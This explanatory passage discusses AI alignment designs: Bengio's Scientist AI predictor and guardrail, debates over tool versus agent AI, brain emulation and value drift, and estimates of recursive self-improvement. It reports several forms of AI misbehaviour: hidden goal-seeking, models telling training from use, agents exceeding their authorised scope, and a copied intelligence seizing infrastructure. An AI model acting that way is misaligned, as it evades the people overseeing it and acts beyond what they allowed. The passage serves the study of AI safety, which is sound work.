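The system then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the data. When the data record that somebody wrote *X*, it must consider "*X* is true" as one possible explanation among any others. One fact can explain what many people wrote, so Bengio and colleagues expect the system to do better by working out the facts than by imitating the writers. For hard questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. This also gives people an argument to inspect.

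The most important requirement is consequence invariance. Developers may not reward, penalise or choose between predictors because of what happens after people use their answers. If an answer changes the world, developers can add the result to the data for a later training run, but it can't affect the current one. Nor can they choose the version that proves most accurate in use, since a version can become accurate by making its forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested". They compare their approach with earlier work on oracles that tried to contain a finished superintelligence, and would rather train the system so that it never develops preferences.

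In the copper example, the predictor could predict the price in three cases: if nobody reads a forecast (100), if people read a forecast of 100 (110), and if they read a forecast of 120 (120). Its training would favour none of these cases over the others. Separate code, written by people and open to audit, determines which forecast to release. If its rule is to release a forecast that stays true after publication, it will release 120. The forecast still influences traders, but through a rule that somebody wrote down and can change. When several forecasts would make themselves true, as with the failing bank, the code must select one by explicit criteria, which can favour the less harmful forecast.

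The same code acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold.

### The safety bound and its critics

The guardrail is only as good as the predictor's estimates, so Bengio and colleagues have to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides danger. Their main result is a bound:

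P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at any score, and training multiplies this by no more than a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. (Those numbers are only for illustration.)

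They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take a coordinated pattern of errors. The predictor would have to underestimate danger consistently on just the questions that matter, and very few possible patterns of error do that. They argue that *C* is small because consequence invariance removes any direct training signal towards such patterns. If both claims are right, greater accuracy also makes the system safer, because a predictor that underestimates danger is less accurate.

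Since 2012, people have disagreed about whether a system good enough at prediction would pick up goals along the way. That is now a disagreement about the size of *C*, which is harder to settle than the algebra. For example, a system might learn to plan because planning helps it think, and this could raise the share of dangerous predictors even without any reward for consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept that a hidden goal-seeking process inside the network remains a concern. They reply that it would either show up in the Explainer's arguments or have to keep up coordinated errors, which they argue are unlikely. That is a reasonable answer, but it rests on assumptions about training that nobody has yet tested at scale.

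Their argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or harms that a single modest error could allow. It measures danger by what could reasonably be inferred from the dataset, so even a perfectly honest predictor will miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The grower who poisoned the river would be no safer with such a predictor if the data contained nothing about that chemical's effect on fish. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but don't give a finished method for achieving it.

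Other critics doubt that such a capable system could stay so detached. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought that a powerful hypothesis generator would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could emerge wherever its model of the world was wrong, even if all its predictions were accurate. The commenter is rather vague about how these goals would arise, but Bengio and colleagues do expect their predictor to model the effects of its own answers, so they can't rely on it being ignorant of itself.

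*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a more concrete objection. If somebody asks how to cure cancer, a truthful answer might include building an AI agent to do it. Even though the oracle would have no aims, the agent people built on its advice might have bad ones. The guardrail should catch such a plan if the predictor recognises the danger, so the objection is strongest for plans whose danger nobody can yet foresee.

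LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI to monitor agents that other companies have built. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the trusted system has similar abilities and costs about the same to run. One answer is that companies are already using untrusted agents and may accept a monitor sooner than a replacement. But the monitor probably can't be much weaker than the agents it watches.

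There is little experimental evidence on this so far. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety argument, proposes experiments to test its assumptions. MATS's *LawZero*, a call for research projects, lists as an open question whether adding information about sources to training text helps language models to generalise. An experimental paper on LawZero's research page, on a different question, found that existing language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. A model might therefore be able to tell training from use, which is one reason to want a predictor with no motive to behave differently in the two. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

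Developing these designs is itself alignment research, although if any of them works, its users may need less such research afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke were deciding what to reward an oracle for, and Bengio and colleagues are trying to control which aims a predictor develops. If a tool is powerful enough to model its readers, showing that it has no aims seems to require much of the theory of an AI's aims that Karnofsky thought building tools would make largely unnecessary.

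### Why tools might not stay tools

Even a safe oracle helps only as long as people keep it an oracle. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that they wouldn't, for two reasons. The simpler one is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, while an agent can act immediately, at any hour, thousands of times over, so a firm that uses an agent gets more done with fewer employees.

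Gwern's other reason is that agents may be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Since those choices are actions, a system that learns to make them well should learn faster than one that only receives what people give it. If so, a developer that refuses to build agents will have systems that are less intelligent as well as slower.

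Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, accepted that agents would have an economic advantage but thought this was a poor reason to give up on oracles. He assumed that the technical problem of making an oracle safe was already solved, and labelled his argument "low confidence".

He argued that avoiding the most dangerous systems will take coordination whatever people build first, because somebody will always be tempted to try a more powerful and less safe design. A carefully restrained agent will also be less effective than an unrestrained one, so people will have to agree to stop at some point. He saw no reason not to stop at an oracle, which could already help them develop technology and think more clearly. If the oracle proved too weak, they could ask it how to build a better one or a safe agent.

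He also thought that stopping at oracles would make agreement easier. With a restrained agent, a single rogue employee might only need to delete the code that makes it ask permission. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work, though he admitted that the barrier might not be high. A rule that an AGI may only put pixels on a screen is also simple enough for outside auditors to check, while a rule limiting an agent's influence would be much vaguer.

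Byrnes got several objections. One commenter said that keeping a person technically in the loop might make little difference in practice, and that a company that had steadily gained from upgrading its AI would insist the next upgrade was harmless too. Byrnes conceded that if coordination is impossible, it doesn't matter which kind is easier. Another commenter thought that building an oracle that isn't secretly an agent is as hard as the rest of the problem. In 2022, Byrnes added a note that the post has some errors and certainly doesn't reflect his current thinking.

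His point about the rogue employee looks weak in hindsight. Tallinn had already described a short program that would repeatedly query a tool and carry out its answers, and the software that now turns language models into agents works in much the same way. The pixel rule is a better argument, because it is much easier to check whether a system is connected to the outside world than to check what it is trying to do.

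### From answering to acting

Since 2025, the economic part of Gwern's argument has looked largely right. In June of that year, TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported that companies including OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees that could do practically any job. They built these agents on the same kind of model that answered questions in chatbots. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* described an interview in which Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents, under pressure to make immediate profits and cut costs.

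There is also some evidence that a company refusing to train models to act would have fallen behind at programming. Developers now give models mathematical and programming problems and reward them for a series of actions that reaches a correct solution. TIME credits this training with large gains, including a rise in the best score on one test of real software engineering problems from 2 percent at the start of 2024 to 71.7 percent in December. Other improvements probably contributed, so this isn't a clean comparison between tools and agents.

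*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) recalls an earlier prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone had a credible way to make them safe, and concludes that society has not rejected them. In 2026, several AI developers reported that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope, but continued to sell agents.

None of this refutes Byrnes's comparison. He claimed only that a ban on agents would be easier to enforce than a limit on how agents behave, and companies didn't have a safe superhuman oracle and then abandon it. But over the last two years, nobody agreed to stop at oracles while doing so was easier. A rule against agents would now have to take away products that people use every day.

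LawZero's plans have also moved toward agents. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio said that he had focused too much on the non-agentic predictor when presenting his work, because the world is demanding and building agents. He next plans to turn the predictor into an agent. The system would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and use those estimates to choose an action. He believes that modified training can give this agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor.

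If he is right, the work on safe oracles would carry over to the agents people want, which would answer much of Gwern's argument. But such an agent would also be very close to Karnofsky's 2011 sketch of a tool that predicts the outcome of every action and reports the best, except that it would take the best action instead of reporting it. Searching through many actions for the one with the highest estimate tends to find cases where the estimate is too high, including actions the predictor wrongly rates as safe. An error that would do little harm in an occasional answer could then decide what the agent does. LawZero states in its announcement of the 2026 safety argument that the argument doesn't by itself cover agents built on top of the predictor.

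Funding may determine whether Scientist AI gets built, even before anyone can judge the mathematics behind it. Wiblin suggested to Bengio that companies would already be investing in it if it were likely to be more capable. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small changes to their current methods. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while a leading-edge model would cost billions.

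## Does a brain emulation bring human values with it, and is it safer to have one first?

Researchers who design safe oracles try to keep unwanted aims out of a machine. Supporters of brain emulation would instead copy the brain of a particular person, who already has aims. If the copy is good enough, it should care about the same things as the original, without anyone having to write them down or train them in. The difficulties lie in making a copy that good and in what people might do with it afterwards.

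### From a brain to a running model

After researchers image slices of a preserved brain, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map, called a connectome, also records how many synapses (junctions where neurons pass signals to each other) join each pair of neurons. It doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, so researchers still have to translate it into a model.

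A 2024 model of the fruit fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, does this about as simply as possible. Each model neuron has a voltage that drifts back towards a resting level. Spikes from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires a spike of its own. A spike from neuron A pushes neuron B by:

sign of A × number of synapses from A to B × *W*

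The sign is positive if A excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them, and *W* is a single constant for the whole brain. For example, if an excitatory neuron makes 20 synapses onto B, an inhibitory one makes 15, and both spike at the same moment, B's voltage rises by 5*W*. To set *W*, the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second and adjusted *W* until a motor neuron used in feeding fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They took the other values from earlier work.

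To run the model, a computer recalculates every voltage at tiny time steps. A model of a person would also have to learn as it ran, so it would need update rules that describe how synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over minutes to weeks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay written with help from an AI model, points out that most demonstrations so far leave these rules out. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

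Researchers disagree about whether slicing dead brains can ever provide enough information for emulation. Eth doubted it, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and may look different outside living tissue, and expected emulation to need nanoscale probes that record activity throughout a living brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had proposed a method without such probes in 2008, combining automated slicing with laboratory experiments on neurons.

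Zanichelli and colleagues are closer to the 2008 plan. They think recording every neuron in a living mammal will remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future. They would first work out how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply what they learn to scans of larger brains.

### How far the work has got

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The table gives their figures for 2025, except for the number of human neurons, which comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

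| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What the models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system | About half | Crawl in a realistic zigzag |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | 70–80 percent, about once a second | Hold position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Part of the brain | Predict responses during feeding and grooming |
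| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2 percent | About 1 million | Reproduce small circuits in the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or about a millionth | Tiny areas, in patients | Test whether computers can handle the scale |

The fly is the best case so far. Its connectome contains over 50 million synapses, and correcting it took 33 person-years. The model by Shiu and colleagues covers more than 127,400 of the fly's neurons. Of the 164 predictions checked against experiments on real flies, 91 percent were right. That is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but most of the tests involved two circuits that were already well understood. The model's neurons also stay silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model mostly ignores neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

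Mapping a whole mouse brain would be a much bigger task than mapping a fly's. The 2025 mouse data cover a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, one five-hundredth of the brain, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is nearly as many neurons as in the whole fly brain and about ten times as many synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of these neurons by hand.

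The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, which matches the low end of a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate, quoted by Asimov Press, of $7–21 billion for correcting a mouse connectome by hand. A human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at the same rate, so human emulation depends on automating nearly all of this work.

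Research on the roundworm suggests that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to emulate a brain. Scientists published the worm's connectome in 1986, but nobody has faithfully emulated the worm yet. When researchers stimulated neurons in its head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. As much as 40 to 50 percent of the connections also differ between individuals, even those of the same age and sex.

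Eon Systems nevertheless announced a success in March 2026. It posted a video of its virtual fly, and its chief executive called the result "a real uploaded animal", as Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, the posts got millions of views, and Eon followed them with a technical account. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that this account made neuroscientists more critical. Eon had joined existing models of the brain and the body, and critics asked how the brain could control the body when there seemed to be no model of the nerve cord between them. Some accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

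Neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a network based on the roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly's body through an artificial neural network. They trained the artificial network by rewarding it for moving the legs as a real fly does. The simulated fly walked, even though roundworms have no legs.

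The scientists who reviewed the paper accepted its warning that realistic movement doesn't prove a model is biologically realistic. But they noted that the experiment couldn't test Eon's own method, because Eon hadn't published a paper or its code. One reviewer asked whether a random network would have worked as well as the worm's. Another pointed out that worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's brain may have contributed something real. That reviewer also asked how the researchers would have known the model was wrong if they hadn't built it wrong on purpose. The same question matters for human emulations, since their values are supposed to come from having the right mechanism inside.

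### Values that nobody has to specify

According to Eth, engineers have to solve two problems to align an AI built from scratch with human values: how to give it any chosen set of values, and how to specify values like fairness and happiness in terms it can use. A faithful emulation doesn't require solving either problem, because an accurate scan copies whatever in a person's brain makes them care about fairness, even if nobody understands how it works.

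The copy would have one person's values, though, and whoever runs it may not share them. An emulated accountant would still love her own children and would probably object to being switched off. Emulation is closer to value alignment than to intent alignment, and how good the emulation's values are depends on who is copied.

Eth thought an emulation would also be less dangerous than a de novo AI if something went wrong. Brains tolerate small disturbances, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. None of the 7 billion people alive when Eth wrote had taken over the world, so one more mind of human ability probably wouldn't do so straight away. Slower self-improvement would give people more time to stop a bad emulation.

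The fact that none of 7 billion people has taken over is not much evidence about emulations, because no biological human has ever been able to copy themselves. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) suggests that a human-level intelligence able to spread copies of itself over the internet might be able to seize control of human infrastructure without first becoming more intelligent.

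Eth summed up the argument in a J-shaped curve that plots expected safety against similarity to a human brain. The curve starts with de novo AI, which bears little resemblance to a brain. As engineers borrow more from the brain, the design gets messier and harder to align with any values they choose, so expected safety falls. Borrowing a few principles of how the brain learns doesn't give an AI human values such as compassion. The system gets those values only near the far end of the curve, where it closely copies a particular brain, and expected safety then rises above its starting point.

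Neuromorphic AI is at the bottom of the curve because it is messy like a brain but lacks the values of any particular person. Bostrom had already argued that this makes it the least safe of the three.

Eth drew the curve from reasoning, without any data. How steeply it rises depends on which features of the brain produce a person's values, and nobody knows which those are. If compassion comes from a few general features that all human brains share, neuromorphic AI might have some of it too. If it depends on fine details of the synapses, shaped over a lifetime, a slightly inaccurate copy could lose it, and the curve would stay low until almost the end.

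In 2017, Eth pictured de novo AI as a set of algorithms that programmers had thought up, which would be tidier than a brain. Language models are less tidy than that, and their inner workings are still mostly a mystery to their developers. But they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and some people think they pick up human values from it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that language models already encode a rich model of human values and moral reasoning, so an emulation wouldn't add much as a reference.

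A system can model human values without having them, just as con artists understand what their victims care about without caring about it themselves. The language model trained on a diary is also limited, because it makes up whatever the diary leaves out. A model trained on everybody's writing has far more to go on, but that writing includes plenty of cruelty and deceit, and later training with rewards can change how the model uses it. Human text probably makes alignment easier by supplying the concepts, but researchers still have to get the model to act on the right ones, including in situations nobody has written about.

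### What could go wrong with a copy

The most basic danger is that the emulation is a poor copy of the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes errors in how neurons respond from moment to moment from errors in the update rules. The brain seems to tolerate momentary errors well, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. But the update rules look delicate. Some antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair memory, and changing one amino acid in an enzyme measurably affects how people think.

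An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore talk like the original on its first day and gradually change over the following months. Eth is probably right that brains tolerate small faults in the short run, but we can't infer from this whether a person's values would survive a year of faulty learning.

Bad update rules also make Eth's psychiatric screening less reassuring, because a psychiatrist who interviewed the emulation on its first day might find nothing wrong. They could even put the emulation into states that no biological brain can reach, and that no psychiatrist has seen in a patient. Most of the remedy is better neuroscience, but alignment research could help with the testing, because its researchers already work on systems whose good behaviour in a test may not last.

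Even a perfect copy might not keep its original values. Eth expected emulations to modify themselves, risking a shift in their values each time, and hoped they would avoid becoming people they didn't want to be. This is the instrumental goal of preserving one's own aims, which in this case would benefit everyone. But it only protects an emulation from changes whose effects it can foresee. Making someone much more intelligent is a bigger intervention than giving them a drug, and according to the essay, its effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of modifying a synthetic AI. Alignment research is directly relevant because the task is to change a mind's abilities without changing its aims.

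Cost would push people towards changes that make emulations cheaper to run. By the essay's estimates, a single emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run. Even if it ran at five times human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

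Distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, is an obvious way to save money. The network might learn to reproduce the next few seconds of behaviour with fairly little compute, but it is much less clear that it could capture how somebody's beliefs develop over months. More importantly, a network that only has to match behaviour may do so for different reasons than the person did. It would then be a simulation, like the diary model, and we would no longer have a strong reason to expect it to share the person's values. Checking what it had learned instead would be an ordinary alignment problem.

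### Profitable workers and groups of copies

Values can also change across a population of emulations without any error or edit. The economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which Eth discusses, describes a world where emulations are cheaper to rent than people. Employers in that world use emulations for nearly all work and make the most copies of the most profitable ones.

Suppose one emulated worker in 100 is willing to skip safety checks and so gets more done. If employers make 10 percent more copies of that worker than of each other worker in every round of copying, workers who skip checks will be a majority after 49 rounds. The workforce's average values would then have changed greatly, even if every copy were perfect.

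Eth expected the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because people would prefer to upload someone better than themselves over someone worse. That is plausible while emulations are rare and the public argues over every candidate. But Eth conceded that in Hanson's world the market would probably have a much stronger influence. Hanson expects it to select for useful traits such as patience, rationality and making fewer mistakes. He also sees at least weak evidence that emulations would be more law-abiding and trustworthy than people are today.

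Alignment research can do little against this kind of selection, since each copy does exactly what a faithful copy should. Labour law and rules on who may copy whom would matter more. The copying rules would also have to cover the theft and abuse of emulations.

Carl Shulman raised a related danger in 2010, arguing that competition could favour groups of copies that act as a single body, which he called superorganisms. A person with thousands of near-identical copies may be willing to be deleted for the good of the group, because the others will keep pursuing the same aims. This could make the group very productive and very hard to resist.

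Eth's point about 7 billion people depends partly on people not combining like this. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, some of whom will refuse orders, leak documents or change sides. A thousand copies of one loyal official might do none of those things. They could still come to disagree once different experiences had changed them enough, but nobody knows how long that would take.

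Alignment researchers who study how AI systems cooperate might be able to detect copies that were secretly coordinating. The larger questions are constitutional, such as whether each copy gets a vote and how many copies of one person may work in the same ministry.

### Would it be safer to have an emulation first?

On Eth's reading, Bostrom came to favour de novo AI over emulation as the first kind of AGI. He expected de novo AI to become the most powerful kind in the end, so people will have to face the danger of introducing it whatever they build first. Starting with emulations adds whatever risk they bring, whereas emulations built after people have survived the introduction of de novo AI should add little further risk.

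Eth accepted that de novo AI would probably follow, but thought that having emulations beforehand could make its arrival much safer. The disagreement is easier to see with some simple probabilities. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if de novo AI comes first. If emulation comes first, let *e* be the risk it brings, and *b* the risk from de novo AI afterwards. People then have to survive both steps, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*). Emulation first is safer only if:

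1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) < *a*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 0.20 and *e* is 0.05. Then *b* has to be below about 0.16, so emulations would have to reduce the risk from de novo AI by about a fifth just to offset the risk they add. If *e* were only 0.01, *b* would just have to be below about 0.19, so a small reduction would be enough.

Eth had several reasons to expect a large benefit. People could choose especially intelligent and ethical researchers to upload, and run them fast enough to get far more alignment research done before de novo AI arrived. Emulations could also give an AI much more human feedback to learn values from than biological people can. A virtual brain should also be easier to join to an AI, as in proposals where the person supplies the wishes and the AI carries them out. Eth thought that if a team of emulated experts failed to make de novo AI safe, biological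 humans would be even less likely to succeed.

Much of this depends on speed. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think 1,000 times faster than people, and perhaps sometimes a million times faster. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the limit at about five times with present chips. The model has to update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step can last only 10 microseconds, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11. Better hardware could raise the limit, but a factor of 1,000 would leave only a tenth of a microsecond per step, less time than a signal takes to travel from one chip to another and back.

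The number of emulations would also be small. According to the essay, 1 percent of the 100 million high-end AI chips forecast to exist by the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do the work of 250 people, whom a laboratory could hire for less. Fifty copies of one exceptional researcher might be worth more than that, but they would fall far short of the thousands of years of extra thought that would make Eth's argument compelling. The argument may also lose its force if AI can do alignment research itself.

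Emulations could even make *b* larger than *a*. Eth pointed out that the world Hanson describes is much more economically competitive than ours, so firms racing to build de novo AI might treat safeguards as optional. So whether emulated researchers would help depends partly on who they worked for.

### The danger of getting neuromorphic AI instead

People who set out to build a brain emulation might end up with neuromorphic AI first. Both require neuroscience and powerful computers, but neuromorphic AI needs only general principles of how the brain works. Researchers could well discover those principles while carrying out the plan to learn how structure determines activity in small animals and then apply this to larger ones. Bostrom thought this might be a reason to promote de novo AI, even if emulation would be safer than both de novo and neuromorphic AI.

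The earlier calculation can take this into account. Let *n* be the chance that an attempt at emulation produces neuromorphic AI first, and *c* the total risk if it does. The risk of making the attempt is then:

*nc* + (1 − *n*)[1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*)]

Suppose that emulated researchers would halve the risk from de novo AI, so that *b* is 0.10, and keep *e* at 0.05. Without any chance of neuromorphic AI, the total risk is 0.145, which is below 0.20. If *c* is 0.35, the attempt is worthwhile only if *n* is below about 27 percent. With these numbers, even an emulation that helpful wouldn't justify a programme with a one in three chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead.

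Eth thought that nanoscale probes would improve the odds. They would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, because emulation needs finer detail. Their drawback is that they would also bring neuromorphic AI forward relative to de novo AI. But Eth expected emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive fairly close together, with de novo AI further away in time, so a shift of a few years would be more likely to change the order of those two than their order relative to de novo AI.

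That reasoning assumed that emulation could arrive before other forms of AGI. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as likely a few decades away. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. De novo AI has advanced so quickly, with so little help from brain scans, that brain research now looks less likely to produce the first AGI. An appendix to the essay, mostly written by an AI, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that the danger from neuromorphic AI has shrunk along with the hope of an early emulation.

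According to the essay, a human emulation would take at least about a year, even with the help of a superintelligent AI. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. Because scanning destroys the brain, researchers would have to test the whole process on a mouse before risking it on a person. Scanning a human brain within a year would then take about 16,000 microscopes. Somebody could buy these in advance, but the order of the steps would be hard to change.

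With *b* at 0.10 and no neuromorphic danger, having emulation first reduces the total risk by 5.5 percentage points, but if a programme has only a 2 percent chance of achieving emulation before de novo AI, the expected reduction is about a tenth of a percentage point. The essay's author sees a useful role for early emulations only if governments agree to a worldwide halt in AI development and it lasts long enough to build them, and puts the chance of both at about 1 percent. Such a halt would also give biological alignment researchers more time, and they could start work on its first day.

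## Why does self-improvement make an AI's first aims matter more?

Both emulations and de novo AI could design their own successors. People would then choose the first system's aims, while later systems would get theirs from a design process that AI runs. How much this raises the importance of the first aims depends on how quickly the successors arrive and how reliably each one inherits its predecessor's aims.

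### From Good to Bostrom

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is an early statement of the alignment problem, and it applies to the first machine in particular.

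Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of something AI can't supply. The paper credits Yudkowsky with popularising, and perhaps coining, the term "recursive self-improvement" when he extended Good's argument.

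Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put both sides of the question into one ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Humans supply nearly all the effort at first. After what Bostrom called the crossover, the system contributes more than they do, and the effort grows with the system's intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but progress slows to a halt if recalcitrance rises steeply enough. This sets out the problem clearly, but nobody knew how to measure either quantity.

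### How fast one doubling follows another

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a quantity that researchers can at least try to estimate. They ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, which they define as everything except hardware, including training methods and data.

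In their toy example, one AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two AIs need a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps growing at that rate, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress slows only in the first, because the difficulty there grows faster than the workforce.

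Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double the software, cumulative research therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, because twice as many AIs fit on the same chips. So the time each doubling takes, relative to the last, is:

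2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

When *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and when *r* is 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long. The toy example has an *r* of about 0.63 in its slowing version and about 1.7 in its accelerating one.

If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 1.2, all the later doublings fit into a little over eight months, however many there are. Under the model, software would become infinitely good by then, so the model has to fail earlier. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware. They see no good reason to think those limits are only just above the level of the first AI that can do all the research.

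### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* while humans still do the research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff grow by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

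Tadepalli lists this alongside figures from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The ranges are not all the same kind of interval, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
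| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson, adjusted for fixed hardware | Several fields | – | 0.5–2 |

Most of the ranges include values both above and below 1, and the data behind them are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls the available measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees. The figures are decent evidence that *r* isn't very far from 1, but they can't settle whether it is above or below 1.

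Tadepalli also doubts that a single number is enough. The usual model treats quantity and quality of research as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can do must also grow fast enough. Otherwise, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress even if efficiency improves. Efficiency still has to improve because, as AI takes on more tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work.

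On recent trends, the share of tasks seems to be growing more than fast enough, while efficiency is close to the threshold. Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, using inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure also depends heavily on efficiency growth, which is uncertain. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

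Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and reach a more cautious answer. They calculate that each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though it is rising.

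### The computing-power objection

All the historical data come from years when researchers' computing power was growing. They use much of that power for experiments, so progress in software might have depended on its growth. They may also have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't keep doing if the scale stopped growing. For these reasons, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed.

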